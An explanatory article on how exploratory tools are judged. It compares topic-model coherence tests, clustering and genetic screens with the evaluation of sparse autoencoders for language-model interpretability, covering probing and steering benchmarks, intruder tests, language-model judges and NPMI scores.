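# How to evaluate exploratory tools: what topic models, clustering and genetic screens teach about sparse autoencoders

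## What exploratory tools do and why they are hard to judge

An exploratory tool produces groups, candidates or concepts that its user did not specify in advance. For example, a biologist might disable thousands of genes to find out which ones a tumour cell needs, or a historian might use a program to sort the words in a newspaper archive into themes. A spam filter is different because someone has already decided which messages are spam, so anyone can count its mistakes.

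Researchers in text analysis, statistics and genomics have used exploratory tools for decades and have developed ways to check them. Since 2023, researchers who study the internals of language models have also had a popular exploratory tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), but they disagree about whether it works. Part of the disagreement is about what "works" means when nobody defined the right answer beforehand.

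### What goes in and what comes out

A topic model turns documents into lists of words. *Probabilistic Topic Models* (Blei, 2013) describes the input as an unorganised collection and the output as an organised one. The model treats each topic as a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary and each document as a mixture of topics in its own proportions. Fitting it means searching for the topics and proportions that make the observed documents probable. People then interpret each topic by reading its most probable words. One list on Blei's slides runs "plants, plant, gene, genes, arabidopsis". The model doesn't label the list, so the reader has to decide that it is about plant genetics.

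A clustering algorithm sorts points into groups. A point can be anything that a row of numbers describes, such as a customer, a cell or a document. In k-means, one of the oldest clustering algorithms, the user picks a number k. The algorithm places k centres, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It produces k groups even if the data don't fall into groups, and an algorithm that measures closeness differently may divide the same points in another way.

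A pooled genetic screen tests thousands of gene knockouts together and produces a ranked list of genes. In the common version, which uses the gene-editing method CRISPR, a laboratory builds a library of guide RNAs, short molecules that each direct a cutting enzyme to one gene. Viruses carry the library into a large pool of cells, at a dose low enough that most infected cells receive a single guide. The researchers then apply a pressure, such as a cancer drug, and later sequence the guides in the surviving cells and in untreated cells. Guides that are rarer in the treated cells point to genes that the cells needed under the drug, and guides that are more common point to genes whose loss helped. The top-ranked genes, called hits, are the candidates for follow-up.

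An SAE takes in activations and gives back features. Activations are the numbers that a language model computes on its way from input to output; at each layer, every token (a word or piece of a word) has a vector of them. Single positions in that vector are hard to interpret, because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. An SAE is a small network that rebuilds the vector from a few active units out of a very large set:

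$$
\begin{aligned}
z &= \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) && \text{(encoder)}\\
\hat{x} &= W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} && \text{(decoder)}\\
\mathcal{L} &= \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 && \text{(loss)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector of $D$ numbers, and $z$ holds the activations of the $M$ features, with $M$ usually much larger than $D$. The network learns the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ (size $M \times D$) and $W_{\text{dec}}$ (size $D \times M$) and the offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, or in some versions everything below a learned threshold. The vector $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty, which is the sum of the absolute feature activations multiplied by a positive number $\lambda$. Some designs drop the penalty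 and keep only the few largest entries of $z$.

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and the set of all features is called a feature dictionary. The loss has no term for what a feature means. Descriptions such as "Arabic text" come after training, usually from another language model that reads the inputs on which a feature is most active and describes what they share. This procedure is called autointerpretation.

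### Why a labelled test set does not settle the matter

People usually test a method by comparing its answers with labels written beforehand. For an exploratory tool, those labels cover only what someone already knew to look for. Klotz and Fraga Dantas (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, match the features of SAEs for image models to concepts that human annotators had marked. They then check each match on pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. This carefully tests whether an SAE recovers the listed concepts, but it gives no credit for a feature that represents something no annotator listed.

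One way around this problem is to hide known answers and test whether the tool recovers them. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) withheld labelled object classes from SAE training, then measured how well single features picked them out. SAEs did better than k-means and principal component analysis, which summarises data along its directions of greatest variation, even though all three methods reconstructed the data about equally well. Expecting SAEs to be as good at finding unknown concepts assumes that those concepts resemble the ones people have already thought to annotate, which may not be true.

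Several answers can also be legitimate at once. One editor might sort a pile of newspaper articles by country and another by subject, and neither would be wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives an example from multilingual systems. Features that track which language a text is in are valuable to someone who wants to control the language of a model's replies, but someone building a search engine that matches meaning across languages wants them removed.

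The labels can also be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports an example from CoLA, a standard collection of English sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature seemed to be active on ungrammatical text, yet it often disagreed with the official labels. When the researchers read the disputed sentences, they found that many labeled grammatical were not. Scoring the feature against the official labels would have counted these correct detections as errors. The researchers then had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the vote differed from the official label in 25% of cases. Language models are imperfect judges of grammar, and an earlier check with native speakers had found only 13% disagreement with the labels. But where the vote and the label differed, the single feature agreed with the vote more often than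 a classifier trained on the official labels did.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

The grammar feature was a side finding in a study whose main result was negative. Nobody has the true list of concepts inside a language model, so no one can check a feature dictionary against it. Kantamneni and colleagues reasoned that good features should at least help with a practical job. They chose probing, which means training a small classifier, the probe, to read some property off a model's activations. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page, and took activations from Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, at the last token of each text. Baseline probes used the raw activations, while SAE probes used only the features, typically 16 or 128, whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and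 "no" examples.

To keep the comparison fair, the researchers simulated a practitioner who chooses among several methods by their scores on validation data and only then looks at the test data. Adding SAE probes to the available methods made the average result slightly worse under normal conditions, although the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks. The researchers had expected readable features to help when there were very few training examples, one class was rare, or some training labels were flipped at random, but they found no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. SAE probes also often did worse than the other methods when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random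 negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) On French translations of the same sentences, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase.

The measured advantage of SAE probes also depended on the baseline. Another group had reported a slight advantage, and Kantamneni and colleagues found one too when the SAE probes used every token of a text and the baselines used only the last. SAE probes then won on 19.6% of the tasks, up from 2.2% before. When the baselines also used every token, the figure dropped to 8.7%.

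*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested two uses of SAEs: detecting a concept in a text, and steering, which means altering a model's activations while it writes so that the concept appears in the output. The 500 concepts came from the published descriptions of SAE features, so each nominally had a matching feature. The strongest rival in detection was also the simplest, difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation of texts without the concept from that of texts with it and uses the result as a detector. It reached an average AUC of 0.942, against 0.695 for the SAEs. When the researchers instead used labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the SAEs rose to 0.917, about level with a classifier that counts words. Most of the detection gap therefore seems to come from the descriptions attached to the features. Wu and colleagues accept part of this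 point, noting that the descriptions lean towards single tokens and miss more abstract ideas.

Choosing the SAE feature with labelled examples did not improve steering, though. On a scale from 0 to 2, the SAEs scored 0.165 without the labelled examples and 0.157 with them. Difference-in-means scored 0.239, LoRA (a form of extra training that takes little compute) 0.615, and asking the model in the prompt to include the concept 0.894.

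Later work has softened the steering result more than the detection result. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) matched features to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. Steering with the selected features came close to the LoRA score on several sites, but not to the prompting score. Some of the gain may come from easier concepts, since prompting improved on the same tags. On detection, the gap also appears where the true features are known. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial data built from a fixed list of features, supervised probes reached an F1 score of 0.974 and the best SAE reached about 0.88. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The newer design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) improves only marginally on other SAEs across the 113 tasks.

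After the two negative studies, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give SAE research lower priority. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think this was the wrong lesson to draw. They point out that probing and steering take a named concept as input, whereas other tasks produce the concept as output, as when a researcher asks which traits of a headline predict clicks. They call concepts of the second kind unknown, even when they are as familiar as surprise, because the researcher could not have said beforehand which concept was the answer.

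They give reasons why SAEs should do worse than probes and prompting on known concepts. An SAE's reconstruction carries less information than the activations it rebuilds, so a probe on the original activations has an advantage. Prompting is strong at steering because developers train language models to follow instructions. But probes and prompts need a concept to begin with, and neither supplies a list of candidates. Errors also matter less in discovery. A feature that misses half the relevant texts is a poor detector, but it can still suggest the concept. The researcher can then label data for that concept directly and set the feature aside, and a bad suggestion will fail at this stage.

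This last argument seems the best part of the reply, but Peng and colleagues pass quickly over the work it requires. Somebody has to run the check, and the argument leaves open how many suggestions fail. A low success rate is tolerable when checking means relabelling some headlines and much less so when it means months in a laboratory. The positive evidence is also still thin. Peng and colleagues rely mainly on two examples. One is a method for generating hypotheses from text, from a paper whose lead author is also joint first author of the position paper. The other is a study of a language model writing a rhyming couplet, in which a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line that ends in that word.

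Kantamneni and colleagues also tried some discovery, so the line between known and unknown is less clear than it looks. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, a feature for punctuation separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82. This led them to notice that the machine texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They then found that an ordinary probe, run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, was also most active on punctuation, and concluded that a baseline would have worked as well. They may be right, but they examined the baseline when they already knew what to look for. They grant that SAEs have one advantage in principle, because an SAE can separate several independent features that bear on the same task, while a probe yields a single coarse direction.

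Peng and colleagues acknowledge two objections. The first is that the problems that matter most, such as steering, involve known concepts, so success at discovery would not justify more SAE research. They answer with a list of open questions in which nobody can name the concept in advance, such as which features of an application sway a language model that screens job candidates. The second is that their dichotomy is too strong and SAEs may yet do well on known concepts. They do not rule that out, and the steering results of Jørgensen and Hansen give it some support. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly advise starting with a well-tuned supervised probe for a known target, and considering an SAE when a reusable vocabulary of features would help with discovery or with many questions at once. These arguments do not provide a way to tell a good discovery from a bad one.

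### Three questions to keep apart

An exploratory tool has done its job if people can understand its output, the output is more than an artefact of the method or data preparation, and it leads to findings that hold up in independent tests.

A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated places in Italy from places elsewhere with an AUC of 0.989, but its machine-written description, "names of researchers and scientific authors", would have misled anyone who relied on it. The punctuation feature was easy to understand, but a researcher who published it as a fact about how machines write would have been reporting how one dataset trimmed its texts. In a hypothetical clustering example, a company might split its customers into two groups and give both sensible names, even though spending rises smoothly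 across customers and the boundary exists only because someone set k to two.

The typical false finding differs from tool to tool, and so does the cheapest way to catch it.

| Tool | Output | Typical false finding | Cheapest follow-up test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic model | Word lists, plus each document's mixture of topics | A "theme" that is only shared boilerplate, such as a newsletter footer | Read a random sample of the documents in which the topic is prominent |
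| Clustering algorithm | Groups of points | A boundary through a continuous spread of points | Shuffle each column of the data separately, rerun, and see whether equally neat groups appear |
| Pooled genetic screen | Ranked list of genes | A gene that ranks high because its guides also cut elsewhere in the genome | Knock out that gene alone, with new guides |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features, usually with machine-written descriptions | A description that does not fit what activates the feature, like the Italian case in Kantamneni and colleagues | Write new texts that fit the description, along with near misses, and see which ones activate the feature |

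## Human tests of whether a group makes sense

The most direct way to find out whether people can understand a tool's groups is to show the groups to people. But if you simply ask whether a group makes sense, cooperative readers can often persuade themselves that it has a theme. In 2009, topic-model researchers replaced the question with a puzzle that has a right answer. Researchers have since adapted it to word vectors, sparse autoencoders and a model of protein structure.

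### Spotting the intruder

In 2009, researchers mostly judged topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model assigns to unseen documents. (Perplexity is the inverse of this probability, normalized per word, so lower is better.) But people used the models by reading their word lists, and a model can predict unseen documents well even if its lists make no sense to readers. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced two tasks that measure directly whether people can make sense of the lists.

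The first task, word intrusion, tests a single topic. The experimenter takes the topic's five most probable words and adds an intruder, a word with low probability in this topic but high probability in another. This makes the intruder unlikely to belong to the topic, while keeping raters from rejecting it just because it is rare. Each rater sees the six words in random order and picks the one that does not fit. In Chang and colleagues' example, most people easily find the apple among a dog, a cat, a horse, a pig and a cow, but they have to guess when the words are car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire. The topic's score, called model precision, is the share of raters who pick the intruder.

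Topic intrusion tests whether the model has matched topics to documents sensibly. The rater reads a document's title and first few sentences, then sees four topics, each as a list of eight words. Three are the topics to which the model gave most weight in that document, and the fourth is a random low-weight topic. The score, topic log odds, takes into account how bad a wrong answer is:

$$
\mathrm{TLO}_d = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(\log \hat\theta_{d,*} - \log \hat\theta_{d,s}\right)
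$$

Here $S$ is the number of raters, $\hat\theta_{d,*}$ is the share of document $d$ that the model assigns to the true intruder, and $\hat\theta_{d,s}$ is the share it assigns to the topic that rater $s$ picked. If every rater finds the intruder, the score is 0, the maximum. Suppose the intruder has a share of 1% and two of eight raters pick a topic with a share of 20%. Each of those two raters contributes log(0.01/0.20), about −3.0, so the document's score, averaged over all eight raters, is about −0.75.

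Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 and 150 topics each. The oldest, pLSI, estimates each document's mixture of topics separately. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the standard topic model, assumes that mixtures follow a common pattern in which topics occur nearly independently. The correlated topic model (CTM) also assumes a common pattern, but one in which some topics can be more likely to appear together. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, solved the puzzles in batches of ten, with eight workers per batch.

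The CTM usually had the best held-out likelihood. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, its average log likelihood per word was −7.387, against −7.427 for LDA and −7.436 for pLSI. But it did worst on both human tasks, while LDA did best at word intrusion in most cases. Chang and colleagues plotted word-intrusion scores against likelihood and found that models that predicted better tended to have less readable topics. They suggest that as the number of topics grows, the topics become too fine-grained to be useful to people.

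Chang and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the CTM's poor result. The CTM learns topics that are related to one another, so the intruder may come from a topic close to the one under test. The intruder is then harder to spot, even if the topic under test is perfectly coherent. This possibility makes the ranking of the three models less certain than the finding that higher likelihood does not always mean more readable topics.

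### How much a score can tell

A small invented example shows what counts as a good score. Suppose a topic's words are oven, flour, recipe, dough and yeast, the intruder is senator, and 15 raters answer. If they all guess, each is right with probability 1/6, so the expected number of correct answers is 15 × 1/6 = 2.5. The chance of seven or more correct answers is

$$
P(X \ge 7) = \sum_{k=7}^{15} \binom{15}{k}\left(\frac{1}{6}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{5}{6}\right)^{15-k} \approx 0.0066,
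$$

or about 1 in 150. Seven correct answers are therefore good evidence that the raters saw something, even though more than half of them got it wrong. With eight raters, it takes five correct answers to reach a similar level of evidence (a chance of about 0.005).

Reaching the threshold is much weaker evidence that a group makes sense when many groups are tested. Among 50 topics that make no sense, the chance that at least one reaches seven correct answers is about 28%. Among 10,000 meaningless features, about 66 would reach it.

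The calculation also assumes that raters who can't see a pattern choose evenly among the six words, and they may not. One of Chang and colleagues' topics contained the words committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis. Seven of the eight raters picked "taxis", which the model had put in the topic, so at most one found the real intruder. Their agreement on the wrong word suggests that they saw a clear political theme with one bad member, although a score of zero or one out of eight would, on its own, suggest a jumble. Anyone who runs the test should therefore keep each rater's answer as well as the share that were correct.

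### Rating a group directly

The main alternative to the puzzle is to ask people to grade each group. In *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010) fitted topics to 55,000 news articles and 12,000 books, showed people the ten most probable words of each topic, and asked them to rate its coherence from 1 to 3. Every rater gave a 3 to a news topic that began "space earth moon science scientist" and a 1 to one that began "king bond berry bill ray". The raters agreed well with one another, with a rank correlation between 0.73 and 0.79 on the news topics, depending on how the researchers combined the scores.

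The raters also unanimously gave a 1 to this list from the books: "act sense adv person ppr plant sax genus applied dis". Here "adv", "ppr" and "sax" are probably a dictionary's abbreviations for adverb, present participle and Saxon. If so, the model had correctly detected a dictionary in the collection, and the raters marked the list down because it doesn't name a subject.

In *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models* (2011), Mimno, Wallach and colleagues also used a three-point scale, and had experts rate topics from medical abstracts. The topics averaged 2.36. Crowdworkers later gave topics from newspapers and an encyclopedia 2.5 to 2.8, but the documents and models differ too much to say whether experts are stricter.

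Ratings are quicker to collect and cover all ten words, but they depend on how each rater understands words such as "related". The intruder puzzle avoids this because its answer is either right or wrong, but it may not be a more accurate measure of the same thing. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, gave both tasks to crowdworkers on the same topics. A newer topic model built on a neural network did better on intrusion, while LDA did better on ratings. The paper mainly criticises the use of automated scores in place of people, but its results also reveal problems with the human tests.

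### How many raters, and which ones

Hoyle and colleagues estimated how many raters are needed to tell a better topic model from a worse one. They simulated two models with 50 topics each, where the worse model had four fewer coherent topics. Simulated raters found the intruder 85% of the time in a coherent topic and 1/6 of the time, by guessing, in an incoherent one. They looked for the smallest number of raters that would detect the difference in at least 90% of simulated experiments, with a 5% false-positive rate. Their main text gives a minimum of 15 raters per topic for both the rating and intrusion tasks, but the appendix describing the simulation gives 15 for rating and 25 for intrusion.

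The appendix figure seems to be the right one for intrusion. Four topics out of 50 change the overall share of correct answers by only 4/50 × (0.85 − 0.17), or about 5.5 percentage points. A rough calculation under the same assumptions gives a detection rate of about 45% with eight raters, 74% with 15 and 93% with 25. By either standard, Chang and colleagues' eight raters were too few to detect a gap of this size. Larger gaps need fewer raters, so close comparisons in the 2009 results are more doubtful than the broad pattern, which appeared in two collections and two tasks.

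More raters don't help if the raters don't recognise the group. Hoyle and colleagues found topics that matched real sections of the *New York Times* but that raters found very hard:

| Start of the topic's word list | What it reflects | Average rating (1 to 3) | Raters who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| city, mayor, state, new_york | City government | 2.53 | 100% |
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc | Company financial results | 1.60 | 77% |
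| condolences, mourns, mourn, board_of_directors | Obituaries | 2.60 | 23% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes | Property listings | 2.00 | 23% |

Random guessing would be right 17% of the time, so the raters did barely better than chance on the obituaries and the property listings. "Bedroom" and "taxes" seem unrelated unless the reader is thinking of a property advertisement. Anyone studying the newspaper would want to know about both groups, but an evaluation based on intrusion alone would count them as failures.

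The obituary topic also got a high rating from the same kind of crowdworkers who couldn't find its intruder. Those who missed the intruder may have chosen "board_of_directors", which fits a death notice placed by a company but seems odd next to "mourn". By contrast, people found the financial topic's words unrelated but still spotted the intruder, probably because an ordinary word stands out among abbreviations. So a group can pass the intruder test because its members look alike, even when raters can't say what it is about.

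Specialist vocabulary causes a similar problem. Hoyle and colleagues asked raters whether they knew the words, and one topic about fungi received an average rating of 2.6 from those who did and 2.1 from those who did not. Chang and colleagues had already removed proper nouns from their documents because early trials required too much encyclopedic knowledge. This made the puzzles fairer but also changed the topics, and for some readers the names are the most useful part of a topic. Hoyle and colleagues conclude that evaluators should consider who the relevant readers are and what they already know.

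### From word lists to features

Researchers applied the intruder test to something close to a feature dictionary years before SAEs became popular. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, learned from the words that appear near it in text. The individual numbers are usually hard to interpret. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) rewrote such vectors as combinations of relatively few entries from a larger learned dictionary. The method uses the same two main loss terms as a standard SAE, but it has no encoder network and solves for each word's activations directly. With one set of vectors, it turned 300 numbers per word into 3,000, of which 91% were zero.

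They ranked the vocabulary by its value on one dimension and took the top four words. The intruder was a word from the bottom half of that ranking that was also in the top 10% of some other dimension. One puzzle consisted of naval, industrial, technological, marine and identity, with "identity" as the intruder. Three judges answered 100 puzzles for the original vectors and 100 for the sparse ones. Their average accuracy rose from 57% to 71%, where guessing would give 20%. (The paper's text describes this as a rise in agreement between the judges, but its results table shows that agreement rose from 70% to 77%.) The improvement is substantial, but the test covered only the top four words on the 25 dimensions that varied most in each set of vectors, so it is weak evidence about a typical dimension or about weaker activations.

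Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the intruder test to SAEs. Most evaluations of SAE features score a written description of the feature, so a low score can mean either that the feature is hard to understand or that the description is bad. The intruder test needs no description. Paulo and Belrose use 32-token passages instead of single words because many features are active on several tokens in a passage. Each puzzle has four passages that activate the feature and one intruder that activates other features but not this one. Markers highlight the tokens on which the feature is active, and in the intruder they highlight random tokens.

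They also test each feature at different activation strengths. They sort a feature's activations by strength, divide them into ten equal groups (deciles), and draw all four activating passages in a puzzle from the same decile. The feature's score is the accuracy averaged over deciles. A feature therefore loses points if its strongest examples share a theme but its weaker ones do not, a problem that a test using only the strongest examples would miss.

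Paulo and Belrose solved the puzzles themselves for 56 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a very small open language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% in the highest deciles. Guessing would find it 20% of the time. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower in the lowest decile than in the highest, but still well above chance.

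They then used five passages that all activated the feature, with one taken from a different activation decile. If a feature only detected whether one thing was present, its strong and weak examples would look alike and nobody could find the odd one out. A language model judge found a weak example among strong ones 51% of the time, which means that many features must respond to somewhat different things at different strengths. The judge did no better than chance at finding a strong example among weak ones. This difference does not fit features that simply measure how much of one thing is present, because both tasks should then be about equally hard.

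### Language models as judges

SAEs often have tens of thousands of features or more, which is too many for people to rate. Hoyle and colleagues spent $2,084.91 on surveys, including a pilot, to evaluate 300 topics. Using a language model as the judge can reduce the cost to a fraction of a dollar per group.

Paulo and Belrose found that a language model can substitute fairly well for human judges. Scores from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. The model tended to score features lower than the humans did, so it did not seem to be finding patterns that people could not see. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, found the intruder only 27% of the time, and its low scores reflect its weakness as a judge more than the quality of the features.

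The human evidence in this comparison is limited, however, because the judges were the researchers who designed the test and they saw only 10 to 20 puzzles per feature. On a smaller set of 40 features, with three to five puzzles each, two human judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87, and Claude's scores had correlations of 0.86 with one judge's and 0.69 with the other's. These results support using a language model to rank features by how readable they are to interpretability researchers, but other readers may not find the same features readable, as the obituary topic suggests.

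*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied the intruder test to proteins, with a language model in place of human raters. Boltz-1 is an open model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, and each SAE feature is active on particular residues. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw four stretches of protein in which the feature was active and one intruder, each 33 residues long. It also saw the protein's name and nearby entries from a curated database. Of 141 features, 17 passed, meaning that the judge found the intruder at least half the time.

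The researchers then checked how much of this a much simpler method could achieve. They wrote a rule that uses only the identity of the highlighted amino acids. Over 5,640 puzzles, the rule was right 36.3% of the time and the language model 34.3%. Of the 17 features that passed with the language model, 16 also passed with the rule. In the 150 puzzles where the intruder's highlighted amino acid matched that of the other four stretches, the language model did no better than guessing. The test had mostly found that some features are active on the same amino acid each time. That pattern is real, but the test gave almost no evidence that the language model could detect anything subtler, such as a shared role in the protein. The prompt may have contributed, since it told the model to start with the amino acid's identity.

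Jedryszek and Crook also found a fault in an early version of the test. The judge could write only 16 tokens, which left it no room to reason, and it scored 17%, about chance, on 20 features already known to track a single amino acid. With 512 tokens it scored 97%. Without those known features as a control, the researchers could have concluded that the SAE had learned nothing readable.

The other fault would have made scores too high. If the experimenter highlights random residues in the intruder, the highlights reveal it, because the real examples are centred on the residue where the feature is most active. A rule that used only the positions of the highlights found the intruder 80.4% of the time. When the researchers copied the pattern of highlights from a real example instead, the rule found it 20.4% of the time. Paulo and Belrose also highlighted random tokens in their intruders, and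 they do not report checking for this problem. Their passages may not be centred like the protein examples, but random highlights could still look more scattered than real ones, so some of their judges' accuracy may come from the highlights alone.

### What a pass leaves open

Passing the intruder test means that the examples share a pattern the judge can see, but it doesn't establish how much of that pattern the feature covers. Two of the Boltz-1 features that passed were a detector for the amino acid tryptophan, active on 98% of all tryptophans in the data, and a feature active on only 0.3% of histidines. The label "histidine" would match every example of the second feature in the puzzle, yet it would wrongly predict that the feature is active on the other 99.7% of histidines. The judge can't catch this error because the puzzle never shows a histidine on which the feature is inactive. Jedryszek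 and Crook had to check coverage separately, against curated annotations and known sequence patterns, and found that this feature picks out histidines in a short motif that is important in a family of enzymes.

A failure doesn't rule out a real pattern either. One feature missed the pass mark, with an accuracy of 42%, but its activations were concentrated where proteins bind zinc. Like the obituary topic, it was a valid group that the judge could not reliably recognise. This is a problem for tools meant to discover things, because judges are least prepared to recognise patterns that nobody has described before. The motifs that Jedryszek and Crook confirmed were all well characterised.

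A readable topic that fits its documents gives the user of a topic model much of what they wanted. With a feature dictionary, researchers usually also claim that the features describe how a model works. The intruder test can't check that claim because the judge only sees inputs, and an SAE could find a readable pattern in the activations that the model never uses to produce its output. Jedryszek and Crook note that SAEs yield hundreds of amino-acid features even from a protein model with shuffled weights. They conclude that researchers would have to intervene on Boltz-1's features and observe what changes to find out whether the model uses them.

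The test also doesn't measure whether a feature is useful. A tryptophan detector is easy to interpret, but a biologist can already find the tryptophans by reading the amino-acid sequence, which is part of the input to Boltz-1.

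## Automated scores that stand in for human judgement

Paying crowdworkers to judge each of a hundred versions of a topic model is too expensive, so developers use automated scores that are supposed to agree with people's judgements. How well the scores agree depends on the models and texts used to check them.

### Counting which words appear together

The most common score for topic models is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). It relies on the idea that words from one theme should turn up near each other in ordinary text. To compute it, you slide a short window, usually ten words long, over a large collection of text called the reference corpus. Let $P(a)$ be the share of windows that contain word $a$, and $P(a,b)$ the share that contain both $a$ and $b$. Then

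$$
\mathrm{NPMI}(a,b)=\frac{\log\dfrac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}}{-\log P(a,b)}
$$

The numerator compares how often the words appear together with how often they would by chance. The denominator rescales the result to run from −1 for words that never appear together, through 0 for independent words, to 1 for words that appear only together.

Suppose "oven" appears in 1% of windows, "flour" in 2%, and both in 0.2% (invented figures). By chance alone, they would appear together in 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02% of windows, so they appear together ten times as often as expected. Their NPMI is log 10 / (−log 0.002) ≈ 2.30 / 6.21 ≈ 0.37. A topic's score is the average NPMI over all pairs of its top words (45 pairs for a list of ten), though some authors sum the scores instead. A model's score is the average over its topics.

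Newman and colleagues proposed the version without the rescaling in 2010. Lau, Newman and Baldwin added the rescaling in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves* (2014) and compared several scores with human judgements. They reused the topics from Chang and colleagues' intrusion experiment, which came from nine topic models per collection (three kinds at three sizes). Crowdworkers rated every topic from 1 to 3. Lau and colleagues averaged the ratings and the NPMI scores over each model's topics and correlated the two sets of averages. With a reference corpus from the same source as the topics, the correlation was 0.98 for the news topics and 0.90 for the Wikipedia topics. Without the rescaling, the Wikipedia correlation was 0.49.

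They also automated the intruder test. A program learned to pick out the planted word from how often the listed words appear together. It needed no human labels because the experimenter knows which word is the intruder. Its results, averaged over whole models, correlated with human success at up to 0.95. For single topics the correlation was between 0.55 and 0.65, compared with about 0.75 between two groups of human judges.

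The high correlations for whole models each rest on only nine points. Even if those points were independent, a correlation of 0.90 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.59 to 0.98, and they were not fully independent, since each kind of model appears three times. So there was decent evidence that NPMI could separate good models from bad ones among the kinds Lau and colleagues tested, weaker evidence that it could judge a single topic, and no evidence that it would work for kinds of model that did not exist yet.

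### A clear winner that readers did not see

Neural topic models became popular in the following years, and their developers kept using NPMI. In 2021, Hoyle and colleagues reviewed forty papers that introduced such models and claimed more coherent topics than an earlier method. None included a systematic human evaluation. Among the papers that used an automated coherence score, 72% used NPMI, but only 28% named the reference corpus. Several papers counted co-occurrence over whole documents instead of short windows, which nobody had compared with human judgements. Only five of the forty tuned all the models they compared.

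Hoyle and colleagues then ran the missing comparison on one classical model, LDA, and two neural ones, the Dirichlet-VAE and the embedded topic model. They tried 164 random settings for each model and kept the version with the highest NPMI. The Dirichlet-VAE scored clearly highest on NPMI, and LDA was clearly second. But in the human results described in the previous section, the Dirichlet-VAE did better on intrusion and LDA did better on ratings.

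To estimate how often a score produces a false winner, they pooled the 150 topics from each collection, drew two random sets of 50, and treated them as the output of two models. They tested whether the automated scores differed significantly between the sets, did the same for the human scores, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. Depending on the collection, the reference corpus and the human task, 31% to 48% of the differences that NPMI flagged did not appear in the human scores. A related score, $C_v$, uses a 110-word window and compares each word's pattern of NPMI values across the list with the pattern of the list as a whole. It did better, and in the best case about one in five of the differences it flagged was false.

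These rates come from sets drawn at random from the same pool, and such sets rarely differ much. If new models were usually much better than old ones, a smaller share of the reported wins would be false. But the forty papers lacked the human tests that could have shown whether their models were better.

### Why the score and the readers disagree

One reason is that NPMI gives rare words higher scores. If two words each appear in 5% of windows, and half of the windows containing one also contain the other, their NPMI is 0.62. If each appears in only 0.01% of windows, the same overlap gives 0.86. A topic full of specialist terms can therefore outscore one full of familiar words that go together equally well. Hoyle and colleagues' raters reported knowing the words more than 90% of the time for LDA and the embedded topic model, but only about 70% of the time for the Dirichlet-VAE, which had the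 highest NPMI.

The largest disagreements between NPMI and the raters show the pattern:

| Start of the topic's word list | NPMI | Average rating (1 to 3) | Raters who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| shareholders, earnings, federated, mci | 0.18 | 3.00 | 81% |
| waterline, conning, turrets, boilers | 0.33 | 1.93 | 65% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |

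The first two topics are both about company finance. The first has an NPMI three times as high as the second because its abbreviations appear side by side in the newspaper's earnings reports, but every rater gave the second the top mark. The words in the last topic are clearly related, although writers may not often use them within ten words of each other.

Rare words do not fully explain the gap between automated and human scores. When Hoyle and colleagues left out the raters who did not know the words, the Dirichlet-VAE's human scores rose, but the automated scores still exaggerated the differences between models.

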